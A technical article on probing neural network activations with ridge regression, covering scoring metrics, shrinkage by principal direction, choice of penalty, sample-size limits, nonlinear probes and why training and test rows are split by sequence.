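# Ridge Probes, Held-Out Blocks and the Pitfalls of Probing Neural Networks

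## What a probe measures

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review or the place a sentence is about. Researchers train the probe on examples with known answers, test it on other examples, and often read the score as a measure of what the network "encodes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent. A common version pairs ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, with a test on blocks of text not used in the fitting.

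A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector and mixes in information from other tokens, usually the earlier ones, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". The vector that one layer computes for one token is called an activation. It holds several hundred numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. Nobody assigned those numbers a meaning, and whatever they represent is a by-product of training the network to predict the next token. The activations of one layer over a set of inputs make up a representation, and a probe is a way of finding out what information that representation contains.

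The method dates from about 2015, when two research groups trained classifiers on static word embeddings, fixed vectors that are the same for a word in every context, to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the "linear classifier probe" for the layers inside a network and found that classes were easier to separate with a linear boundary in deeper layers. From 2016 to 2019 researchers probed sentence vectors, translation systems and then the first large pretrained language models for tense, word class, sentence structure and many other properties. Many probes scored well, but there was little agreement on what a good score meant. When Yonatan Belinkov reviewed the field in *Probing Classifiers* (2022), researchers were crediting representations with "quality",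 "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms.

### From network to score

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, August 2026), for example, tests whether a language model keeps a running estimate of the hidden causes behind the text it reads. Nobody knows the hidden causes of ordinary text, so Jerpelea planted one. He had a larger model write the text while its activations were pushed slightly in one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about twenty tokens on average before switching to a neighbour. Since Jerpelea knew the rules for these switches and the writing model's word probabilities, he could compute the probability an ideal reader would assign to each direction at every token. He then trained a twelve-layer network on the text alone and tested whether its activations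 contained those eight probabilities.

The researcher first freezes the network's weights so that training the probe cannot change them, then runs the network on labelled inputs and stores its activations at a chosen layer. Each activation becomes one row of a table, which here contains 768 numbers and the eight probabilities that serve as the target. If the property belongs to a whole sentence or document, the table has one row per example instead, often the activation at the last token.

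Jerpelea used ridge regression to find the weights that best turn 768 numbers into eight. He fitted them on 4,000 documents of 256 tokens each, roughly a million rows. These documents were not in the network's own training text. He then scored the probe on rows from 1,000 other documents. Scoring it on the rows used for fitting would inflate its score, since a model with hundreds of adjustable weights can fit a good deal of the noise in those rows. Splitting the data by document also matters, because tokens from the same document resemble each other.

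Researchers usually repeat the procedure at every layer. Jerpelea's best layer reached an R² of 0.49, and the probe gave the true direction the highest value 57.7% of the time.

### Accuracy and R²

The second of these figures is an accuracy, the usual score when the property is a category:

accuracy = (test rows the probe labels correctly) / (all test rows)

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. Random guessing among Jerpelea's eight directions would be right about one time in eight. Even his ideal reader, who knew the rules of the walk and the writing model's probabilities, named the active direction only 76.2% of the time, so an accuracy of 57.7% is about three quarters of the best achievable. Guessing is much more accurate when one category is far more common than the others. Guetschel, El Ouahidi and colleagues (2026), in *What masking geometry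 works best for EEG foundation models?*, ran ridge probes on networks trained on brain recordings, and in one of their twelve datasets 97.5% of the recording windows have the same label. A probe that always gave that label would score 97.5% without learning anything. They therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each category and would give such a probe 50%.

When the property is a number, such as a date or a probability, the usual score is R². Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define the version for new data as a contest between two predictors. One is the fitted model. The other ignores the inputs and always answers with the mean of the training data. For a given set of test rows the score is

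R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − m)²

where yᵢ is the true value for test row i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction, m is the mean of the training values, and both sums run over the test rows. Perfect predictions give 1. A probe that does exactly as well as the constant answer gets 0, and a probe that does worse gets a negative number, with no lower limit.

R² can be negative, despite its name. On the rows used for fitting, an ordinary least-squares model with an intercept never does worse than predicting the mean, because it can predict the mean with its other weights set to zero. On new rows, it can do worse. The documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score* function gives an example in which the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8. Predicting the mean, 2, every time would give a total of only 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

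That routine takes its mean from the test values, which can change the sign of R². One of Guetschel and colleagues' tasks was to predict a drowsiness score between 0 and 1 for people the probe had not seen. The four test subjects happened to be more alert than the training subjects, with a mean of 0.385 against 0.498. By the software's definition, answering 0.498 every time scored −0.413, and the ridge probe on a published brain-recording network scored −0.355. The probe therefore beat the constant answer despite its negative score. With the training mean, as in the formula above, the same predictions score about +0.04, which is still very weak. A reader needs to know which mean was used before concluding anything from a negative R².

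### What "encodes" can mean

When a probe scores high, researchers usually conclude that "the network encodes the property". This claim can mean at least three things, which are easier to distinguish with a toy example. In the bracket string ([{}]), the property could be depth, the number of brackets still open. The depth after each of the six tokens is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose a network stores its reading history as a single binary number, appending a 1 for each opening bracket and a 0 for each closing one. As it reads three opening brackets and then three closing ones, it holds 1, 11, 111, 1110, 11100 and 111000, which are 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 and 56 in decimal. Depth is fully *recoverable* from this number, since it equals the number of ones minus the number of zeros in the binary form. But no linear function of the number gives depth, because the number grows with every token, while depth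 rises and then falls.

Suppose instead that the network keeps two numbers, the counts of openings and closings so far. The six activations are (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), and depth is the first number minus the second. Depth is therefore *linearly readable*. A linear probe can compute it with weights of +1 and −1, and it will learn those weights given enough examples.

A probe's score does not show whether the network uses depth. Suppose the network's task is to predict the next bracket. After `([{`, the only legal closing bracket is `}`, because `{` was opened last. Knowing that the depth is 3 is not enough to determine which kind of bracket to close. A network could keep a perfect count of open brackets but choose the closing bracket without using that count, and the probe's score would be the same as if it did use it.

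Recoverability is the weakest of these claims and is often nearly trivial. Hewitt's 2019 blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out that if a representation preserves the whole sentence, a complex enough probe can extract anything from it that could be extracted from the sentence itself. Similarly, we can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise objects.

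A ridge probe directly tests linear readability under particular conditions. Hewitt states them as a testable hypothesis: the features predict the property, a specified family of functions can access them, the training procedure and dataset are fixed, the result carries over to held-out examples, and it beats a baseline representation. Each condition can fail on its own. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained networks on bracket strings and fitted a ridge probe for depth. On strings like those used for fitting, which had a mean depth near one, R² was 0.44. On much deeper strings, with a mean depth near five, R² dropped to −1.00, although the correlation between predicted and true depth was still 0.38. The probe still ranked deep positions above shallow ones to some extent, but its predicted depths were far off.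 Correlation ignores errors of offset and scale, which lower R². Depth was therefore linearly readable in this network only for a stated range of strings.

A good score on properly new data also shows that the information is recoverable, since a linear function is a function. A bad score does not show that it is unrecoverable, since a linear probe fails on the binary code even though the information is complete. Neither score shows that the network uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and watching the network's behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues removed the depth directions their probe had found, the network's accuracy hardly changed. Barez and colleagues reach much the same view of what probes can show. They accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers and as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments. They reject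 conclusions about use from a probe alone, as well as the inference from a low score to absence.

### What counts as a fair score

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) use a probe for this kind of comparison in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, which studies whether a language model can tell where someone has altered its activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training, nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to the activations of one, and asked the model which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activation at the last token, where the model has to answer. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time on passages it had not seen, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.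 The information was therefore linearly readable at the last token long before the model could report it.

Using the probe alone would have hidden that gap. It would also have hidden that the same kind of probe reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights, against 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels. Part of what the probe picks up therefore comes from how the network is built rather than from training.

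Jerpelea's 0.49 needs the same kind of context. He trained another network on text in which the hidden direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, so that it had no ring to learn. A probe on this network reached 0.41 on the same test documents. The evidence that the first network learned the ring is therefore the gap of 0.08, which is much less impressive than 0.49.

Belinkov's review uses an invented score of 87.8 to show that a probe's score is hard to call high or low on its own. The score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's dataset, so a researcher can raise or lower it by changing the probe or its dataset without changing the network. The dataset only approximates the property of interest, and the researcher has to choose that property in advance, so a probe will not find anything nobody thought to look for. Belinkov concludes that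 absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, and that relative claims about how easily one can extract a property are easier to support with good controls.

A ridge probe's score on held-out text is a fair measure of what a network's activations make linearly readable only if certain conditions hold. The penalty on the weights must not be so strong that the probe misses a signal that is there. The held-out text must differ substantially from the training text, and the probe must not be able to score well by memorising which words go with which labels. If the wider claim is that the network worked something out, the score must also beat what simple facts about the input would predict without the network. Readers can't tell from an R² of 0.49 alone whether these conditions were met.

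## How ridge regression reads a representation, and what it misses

A linear probe does not strictly need a penalty. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training rows, and with a million rows of 768 numbers, as in Jerpelea's experiment, the result would probably differ little from ridge. Most probing datasets are far smaller. *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes a penalised probe for classification, describes language-model probing as typically having many dimensions and few labelled examples. Least squares does badly under those conditions because it fits too much of the noise. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026), a study of networks that learn to simulate an environment for planning, reports that an unpenalised probe on a 768-number representation gave strongly negative R² for some properties.

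The penalty prevents this, but it also makes some properties harder to find than others.

### The ridge solution

Write the probe's table as two matrices with the same rows, A for the activations and Y for the targets. Subtract the mean from every column, so that the probe needs no separate intercept. Ridge regression then chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by the penalty λ. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, so −2Aᵀ(Y − AW) + 2λW = 0. Moving everything that contains W to one side gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

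W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) traces this formula to Hoerl and Kennard (1970) and first explains it as a fix for a numerical problem. With λ = 0 we have to invert AᵀA, which is impossible when there are more columns than rows and unstable when some columns nearly repeat others. Adding λ to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue of AᵀA by λ, so the inverse exists. If two columns are identical, least squares could give them weights of 1,000 and −999 as easily as ½ and ½, whereas ridge always gives them equal weights.

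### Shrinkage by direction

The rows of A form a cloud of points, with one dimension per column. The cloud's principal directions are its longest axis, then the longest axis at right angles to that one, and so on. The singular value decomposition A = USVᵀ finds these directions and gives a singular value s for each direction v. The sum of the rows' squared positions along v is s², which equals the variance of the activations in that direction times the number of rows.

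Substituting the decomposition into the ridge solution gives a sum over directions:

W = Σⱼ vⱼ · sⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ) · uⱼᵀY

With λ = 0 the middle factor would be 1/sⱼ. Ridge therefore takes the least-squares weight along each direction and multiplies it by

fⱼ = sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)

This shrinkage factor is close to 1 where s² is much larger than λ and close to 0 where it is much smaller.

Suppose λ is 100 and the target depends linearly on only one direction, with no noise. The probe's prediction is then f times the true value, the error is (1 − f) times the true value, and R² is 1 − (1 − f)².

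| s² of the direction | Shrinkage factor f | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

All three targets are perfectly linear functions of the activations, yet their R² scores range from 0.99 to 0.17. The activations hardly vary along the direction with s² = 10, so the probe needs large weights to produce predictions of the right size, and ridge penalizes large weights. The predictions in the bottom row are eleven times too small, but their correlation with the true values is still 1, which is one reason to report correlation alongside R².

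The factors also measure how flexible the fitted probe is. The sum of the fⱼ over all directions is the probe's effective degrees of freedom. Without a penalty, every factor is 1 and the sum is the number of independent columns. For example, if a representation has 101 directions, one with s² = 1,000 and a hundred with s² = 10, then at λ = 100 the effective degrees of freedom are 0.91 + 100 × 0.09, or about 10. The probe is then roughly as flexible as a least-squares fit with ten weights, although it has 101.

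Since s² grows with the number of rows, the same λ has less effect in a larger dataset. With ten times as many rows, an s² of 10 would become 100, and the bottom score in the table would rise from 0.17 to 0.75. s² also depends on the units of the activations, so researchers usually standardise each column first, using means and standard deviations from the training rows alone. *RAPTOR* does this so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of penalty. Standardising gives the columns equal variance, but the principal directions can still differ widely in s². If most of the columns rise and fall together, the direction they share will have a far larger s² than the rest.

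### Why noise matters

Lowering λ would close the gap in the table. At λ = 0.01, all three targets score above 0.999. A researcher who tuned λ on noiseless data would choose a similarly low value, since shrinking the weights would gain nothing. Hastie gives a Bayesian version of the same point. Ridge is the best estimate if the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero and λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights, so the right λ is zero when there is no noise.

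Real targets contain noise, meaning anything in them that no linear function of the activations predicts: labelling errors, chance, or a nonlinear part of the property. Least squares fits some of that noise along every direction, useful or not. To see the effect, go back to the representation with 101 directions. Let the target depend on one of them, let the signal's squared values add up to 100 over the training rows, and give each row's label independent noise with variance 1. From Hastie's formulas for bias and variance, the expected squared error over an equal number of similar new rows is

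100(1 − f)² + Σⱼ fⱼ²

where f belongs to the useful direction. The first part is signal lost to shrinkage. The second is fitted noise, and every direction adds to it. Dividing the total by 100 and subtracting from 1 gives R² against the noise-free target.

At λ = 0, R² is about −0.01 whichever direction carries the target, because the fitted noise is as large as the signal. If the target lies along the high-variance direction, the best λ is about 100. That penalty barely shrinks the coefficient on the useful direction but shrinks the hundred others nearly to zero, and R² is 0.98. If the target lies along one of the low-variance directions, any λ shrinks its coefficient by the same proportion as the other ninety-nine. The best λ is then 10, and R² is 0.49. The two signals are equally strong, noisy and linear, and λ is optimal in each case, but the gap remains because ridge regression applies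 the same penalty to every direction.

This is a real drawback, but it is usually worth accepting when the data are noisy. Hastie simulated a regression with 100 rows and 54 columns in which a perfect model would explain 77% of the variance. The least-squares weights were far from the true ones, and ridge weights at a well-chosen λ were much closer. Some low-variance directions should also be shrunk. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, prove that least-squares probes amplify low-variance directions whose correlation with the target is spurious. They tested probe directions by intervening on a toy transformer and on Llama-2-7B, an open language model. The directions became more faithful to how the network works as λ rose to a certain point, and less faithful beyond it.

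### Choosing the penalty

Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so researchers try a range of values and keep the one that predicts best on rows left out of the fitting. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher removes one row, fits the probe on the rest, predicts the missing row, and repeats this for every row. With 10,000 rows and twenty values of λ, doing this directly would take 200,000 fits, but ridge regression has a shortcut that needs only one fit for each λ.

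The fitted values are a linear function of the labels, Ŷ = HY, where H = A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀ. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ measures how far row i's own label pulls the prediction for row i. The error the probe would have made on row i without training on it is

yᵢ − yᵢ* = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the ordinary fitted value and yᵢ* the prediction from a probe fitted without row i. Hastie's proof is short. Fit the probe without row i and note its prediction yᵢ*. Now put the row back with yᵢ* as its label. The fit does not change, because the new point already agrees with it exactly. Next, change the label from yᵢ* to the true yᵢ. This moves the prediction by Hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − yᵢ*), and it arrives at ŷᵢ. Rearranging gives the formula. If a row has a fitted error of 0.2 and Hᵢᵢ = 0.5, its leave-one-out error is 0.4.

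The diagonal entries of H add up to the effective degrees of freedom, so the correction is large when the probe is flexible relative to the number of rows. A related method, generalised cross-validation, replaces each Hᵢᵢ with the average of the diagonal entries. One singular value decomposition gives H for every λ. *Ridge Regression* (2019) reports that the shortcut takes the same amount of computation as using a single split into training and validation rows.

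Leave-one-out has other advantages. *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) argues for a different way of choosing λ but acknowledges that leave-one-out is deterministic and nearly unbiased. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that in large samples the λ it selects performs as well as the best possible λ. Current probing work relies on it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which probes for facts such as the location of a place, uses scikit-learn's version with 29 values of λ between 0.01 and 100,000 for transformer activations. The range has to be wide, and if the selected λ is at either end, that suggests a better one lies outside the range.

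These guarantees assume independent rows. When rows come in related groups, such as tokens from one document, the researcher has to leave out whole groups. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) gives a fast approximation for this.

### Predicting the score from the directions

The toy calculation assumed that new rows vary along each direction exactly as the training rows did. With few rows this is too optimistic, since the training rows give a distorted picture of the cloud. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, use a formula from statistical physics that allows for this. They wanted to know why very different image-recognition networks predict brain activity about equally well. Their formula gives the expected error of a ridge regression, as a fraction of the target's total squared size,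 as a sum over principal directions:

E = Σᵢ aᵢEᵢ, with Eᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(neᵢ + κ)²]

Here n is the number of training rows and eᵢ is the variance of the representation along direction i, so neᵢ plays the part of s². The remaining terms have these meanings:

- aᵢ, which Canatar and colleagues write as Wᵢ, is the share of the target's variance that lies along direction i. The shares add up to 1.
- Eᵢ is the fraction of that share which the probe still gets wrong after n rows. It starts at 1 with no data and falls fastest where the variance is high.
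- κ is an effective penalty, the solution of κ = λ + κ Σᵢ eᵢ/(neᵢ + κ).
- γ = Σᵢ neᵢ²/(neᵢ + κ)² is a number between 0 and 1, and dividing by 1 − γ raises the error in every direction.

If we compute the shrinkage factors with κ in place of λ, the formula becomes Eᵢ = (1 − fᵢ)²/(1 − γ), which is the error in the table above divided by 1 − γ. The equation for κ rearranges to κ = λ/(1 − d/n), where d is the effective degrees of freedom computed with κ. κ is about equal to λ when there are many more rows than degrees of freedom, but it can be many times λ when rows are scarce. A shortage of data therefore acts like a heavier penalty and affects low-variance directions most. γ is the sum of the squared shrinkage factors divided by n, and it is small when rows are plentiful.

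Canatar and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the measured errors of regressions from 516 layers of 32 image networks to recorded responses in four visual areas of the brain. They trained on 60% of the images. Predicted and measured errors agreed with an R² of 0.97 for the two later areas, V4 and IT, which had 3,200 images, and 0.9 for the two early areas, V1 and V2, which had only 135. This is a very good match, since nothing in the theory was fitted to the measured errors. But every regression used a penalty λ of 10⁻¹⁴, which is practically none, and they leave tuned penalties to future work. The experiment therefore supports the formula's treatment of variance and sample size better than its treatment of λ.

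The mathematics does not require the target to be a brain. The derivation starts from one function that turns inputs into features, another that turns inputs into target values, and a random sample of inputs. In a probe, the inputs are texts, the features are activations and the target is the property of interest. The sample must be large, its rows must be independent draws, and the input must determine the target. Jerpelea's eight probabilities meet the last condition because they can be computed from the text, but tokens from the same document are not independent draws. The formula is therefore a better guide to what drives a probe's score than to its exact value.

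In particular, it separates how variance is spread over the directions from where the target lies among them, which a single R² mixes together. Canatar and colleagues took a trained ResNet50, a standard image network, and an untrained copy, and calculated the error they would get by combining the variances of one with the alignments aᵢ of the other. For area IT, the trained network's alignments gave a lower error with either set of variances. Training improved the score mainly by changing where the brain's signal lay among the directions, although it also changed the variances a lot.

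The formula also implies that the number of training rows can change which of two layers scores higher. A property encoded along low-variance directions contributes almost its full error when there are few rows, but that error disappears when there are many. The layer that scores higher with 500 rows could therefore score lower with 50,000.

### Features that carry little variance

This matters because, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases*, networks often don't give the most variance to the properties they use most. In their main example, a small network has one output for an easy feature, the value of one input, and another for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new data. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one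 about 5%, even though each determined one yes-or-no answer through one linear step.

In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the network uses these representations. By adding a multiple of the hard feature's direction to the activations, they could flip the network's answer about the hard feature on every test item without changing its answers about the easy one. They could also flip its answers about the easy feature without changing those about the hard one. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations, as expected if that feature accounts for less variance. When they kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at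 chance until they kept at least four. Ridge regression has a similar but gentler effect, because it shrinks the contribution of low-variance directions instead of removing them.

Easy features take up more variance partly because the network learns them first, and training it on the hard feature first narrows the gap. There are also several ways to compute a complicated feature, which spread its variance over more directions. Features that were common in the training data took up more variance than equally difficult rare ones, and in transformer decoders, features the network had to report earlier in its output took up more than later ones. Easy features did not always take up more variance. In ResNets trained on images of single objects, shape took up more than colour, although colour is easier to learn. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly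 switches off parts of the network during training, the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one.

A tenfold difference in variance corresponds to the top two rows of the table, so at λ = 100 a ridge probe's scores would be 0.99 for the easy feature and 0.75 for the hard one. But the network's own last layer reads the hard feature off these activations without error, so a ridge probe with enough clean examples and a tuned λ should be able to as well. Lampinen and colleagues did not show such a probe failing. They predicted the activations from the features, to measure how much variance each feature explains. Their results show that variance is a poor guide to a feature's importance, which matters because ridge shrinks low-variance features the most. Hard features become easier to miss as a layer holds more features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on additional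 easy features, the hard one moved to later principal components. A language model's layer presumably holds thousands of features, and a probing dataset may have a few hundred rows. If a ridge probe scores higher for sentiment than for some subtle grammatical property, the difference may only mean that the network learned sentiment earlier.

### A separate penalty for each group

Banded ridge regression relaxes the rule that one penalty has to serve all directions. It sorts the columns of A into groups and gives each group its own λ:

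‖Y − Σᵢ AᵢWᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²

Here Aᵢ holds the columns of group i. Giving each group its own penalty λᵢ is equivalent to dividing its columns by √λᵢ and then running ordinary ridge with a penalty of 1, so choosing the penalties means choosing how to scale each group. A group with a very large λᵢ contributes almost nothing to the predictions.

In the example with 101 directions, the best R² for a target along a low-variance direction was 0.49. If we knew that the useful direction belonged to a certain group of ten, we could give the other ninety-one huge penalties. The best λ for the group would then be 1, and R² would rise to 0.91.

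The method comes mostly from brain imaging, where researchers predict activity from several descriptions of the same film or story. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, predicted brain responses to short films from 22 groups of features, ranging from motion to word meanings. Banded ridge using all 22 groups together predicted new data better than ordinary ridge did with either all the groups or the single best one. For most of the best-predicted points in the brain, banded ridge drew on the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.7 groups, compared with 2.4 to 10.3 for ordinary ridge. In another test, the groups were seven layers of an image network. Ordinary ridge spread its predictions over all seven, which made brain areas appear to match the middle layers more than they did.

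A researcher probing a language model can use the same idea to combine several layers, or to combine activations with simpler inputs such as static embeddings, without letting the group with the largest values dominate. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) similarly gives simple features, such as word position, their own penalties.

Searching for several penalties takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations multiplies with each group. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) tried 18 values for each of two groups, or 324 combinations, separately for every point in the brain. A longer search is also more likely to fit the validation data by luck, and *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* warns that a group can improve predictions on the validation data but worsen them on the test set. The larger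 problem for probing is that the researcher has to know the groups beforehand. If a weakly represented property shares a layer with a thousand others, nothing shows which columns encode it. Rescaling every principal direction to equal variance would not solve this, because it would amplify the useless directions along with the useful one.

### Too few examples

A low score may also come from a dataset that is too small to show anything. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies probes that auditors use to check whether a language model represents gender, race, religion or age. It scores them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. In all six models and for all four attributes, the AUC was 1.000 when every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman". With 300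 sentences, only 30% of which contained a marker, it was between 0.67 and 0.73. In the paper's opening example, an auditor tests one model three ways and gets 1.0, 0.70 and 0.55. The last score, from only a hundred sentences with sparser markers, is statistically no different from guessing.

Hai and Li treat the audit as a hypothesis test and calculate the smallest share of marked sentences at which it could succeed. For weak signals this detectability threshold is

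α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(D√n)

where n is the number of test examples and D is the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations. The terms z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the auditor accepts a false alarm and how often a real signal should be found. For 5% false alarms and 80% detection they add up to about 2.5. If the classes are one standard deviation apart, an audit with 100 test sentences then needs about half of them to carry a marker. With 2,500 sentences, a tenth is enough. Halving the detectable share takes four times the data.

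Below the threshold, a probe can be expected to score near chance whether or not the model represents the attribute. Hai and Li therefore recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". The threshold is optimistic because it assumes the best possible linear probe. On artificial data, where they knew the true distance between the classes, real probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times as many marked examples. In the language models, the classes were between 8 and 40 standard deviations apart, so far that distance no longer mattered much. An audit with 300 sentences still needed at least 5 or 6% of them to contain a marker.

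Repeating cross-validation can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hai and Li repeated theirs with five different random splits, which is common practice. The five results are not independent, because every split uses the same sentences. Treating them as independent produced false alarms in 22 to 37% of tests on pure noise, instead of the intended 5%.

Their probes were logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, and the formula is for AUC, so the reasoning applies to R² but the constants do not. An R² near zero from a few hundred rows means little until the researcher has worked out how strong a signal must be to be detectable with that many rows. A simple check is to refit the probe on half of the training rows. If the score drops noticeably, the full set was probably too small as well.

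Some low scores in this study come from random labels rather than a fault in the probe. When 70% of the sentences contain no marker and are labeled at random, no probe can classify those sentences better than chance. Hai and Li calculate that the best possible AUC is then about 0.755, however flexible the probe.

### Nonlinear properties and flexible probes

More data or better tuning doesn't help when the property isn't a linear function of the activations, as with bracket depth in the binary code. For a simpler example, suppose a layer stores two yes-or-no facts, each as +1 or −1 along its own direction, and the property is whether the two facts agree. Multiplying the two numbers gives the answer exactly, but if all four combinations are equally common, a ridge probe's R² is zero at every λ.

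The obvious remedy is a more flexible probe, usually a small neural network with one hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which would easily learn the agreement property. Comparing the two kinds of probe can also indicate the form in which a network stores a property. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains a ridge-penalised linear probe and an MLP at every layer to identify a word's base form and its grammatical endings, and uses the difference between their results to judge whether the information is linear. A more principled argument for flexible probes is that the network's later layers are themselves nonlinear, so a property that takes one nonlinear step to extract may be just as useful to the network as one that takes none.

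The main argument against flexible probes is that, as in the camera example, a good score may come from computation done by the probe. Dupré la Tour and colleagues prefer linear regression because it can score well only if most of the computation has already been done in the features. A flexible probe also has more room to memorise its training labels. Its results are harder to follow up too, because an MLP doesn't give researchers a direction to remove from the activations or add to them, as a linear probe does.

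In practice, nonlinear probes often do little better than linear ones. *World Properties without World Models* cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that nonlinear probes add little when predicting places and dates. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that an MLP closed at most about 0.75 percentage points of the linear probe's shortfall in accuracy. Hai and Li found the same in a setting that should have favoured nonlinear probes. They placed two classes on a curved surface, where a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between the classes instead of the longer distance along the surface. A nonlinear probe could in theory recover the difference, but MLPs and other nonlinear probes recovered almost none of it once there was noise in all directions.

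These results cover only a few kinds of property, so they do not show that networks store everything linearly. They do suggest starting with a ridge probe, which better measures how linearly readable a property is, and using an MLP mainly when the ridge score is low, to find out whether the information is missing or present in another form. A low ridge score can also result from the choice of labels. The best-known nonlinear case, the board-game network Othello-GPT, turned out to be linear once researchers labelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

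## Why training and test rows are split by sequence

The ridge formulas for choosing λ and for predicting a probe's error assume independent rows, but rows from the same sequence are not independent. A document of 256 tokens supplies 256 rows, all from a single text with one author and usually one topic. If a researcher divides rows into training and test sets at random, nearly every test row comes from a document that also has rows in the training set, and the probe can score well by using features specific to that document.

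### What the tokens of a sequence share

Activations from the same sequence resemble each other partly because each one depends on the tokens before it. If rows are split 80/20 at random, about 24 of the 30 tokens before token 31 are in the training set. Tokens 30 and 31 also have almost the same preceding text and position in the document. Topic, language and style seldom change from one token to the next, and they affect every activation.

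Rows from the same document also tend to have similar labels. A date or a sentiment often belongs to the whole document, so every row gets the same label. Other properties change slowly. Jerpelea's hidden directions lasted about twenty tokens on average, so two neighbouring tokens have the same direction about 95% of the time. In an 80/20 row split, 96% of test tokens have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A flexible probe that matched a test token to its neighbour and copied the label would beat even Jerpelea's ideal reader. Splitting by document, as he did, prevents this copying.

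This leakage occurs only if tokens in the same sequence have both similar activations and similar labels. If their activations were alike but each token's label were independent of the others, recognising the sequence would not help the probe.

### A high score on a coin flip

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 sequences of 50 tokens, and a coin is flipped for each sequence. All the tokens in a sequence get the label +1 for heads or −1 for tails, and 50 flips land heads and 50 land tails. Each token's activation has 100 numbers, with a 1 in the position for its sequence and 0 everywhere else. The activations therefore encode only which sequence a token is from and contain no information about the coin flips.

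In an 80/20 row split, each sequence has about 40 rows in the training set and 10 in the test set. Every direction that separates the sequences then has an s² of 40, so at λ = 10 the shrinkage factor is 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8. The probe predicts 0.8 for every token of a heads sequence and −0.8 for every token of a tails sequence. Accuracy is 100%, and R² is 0.96 because the squared error per row is 0.04, compared with 1 for always predicting the mean.

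If the rows are instead split by sequence, 80 whole sequences go to training and 20 to testing. Each test sequence's place is zero in every training row, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. The probe therefore predicts the training mean for every test row, and R² is 0.

A heavier penalty would not have exposed the problem, since the row split still gives an R² of 0.49 at λ = 100. Tuning λ on randomly chosen rows inflates R² further, towards 1, because it favours the smallest λ available.

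A linear probe can learn a label for each sequence even though real activations have no separate dimension for each one. Suppose each sequence shifts the activations of its tokens by a random vector. In a layer with 768 dimensions, an unpenalised probe can then fit any labels for up to 768 sequences. With more sequences, it can fit a share of a meaningless label's variance roughly equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of sequences. That is still 19% for the 4,000 documents in Jerpelea's training set. Many probing datasets have only a few hundred sequences, so a row split could let a probe on such a layer fit nearly anything that stays constant within a sequence.

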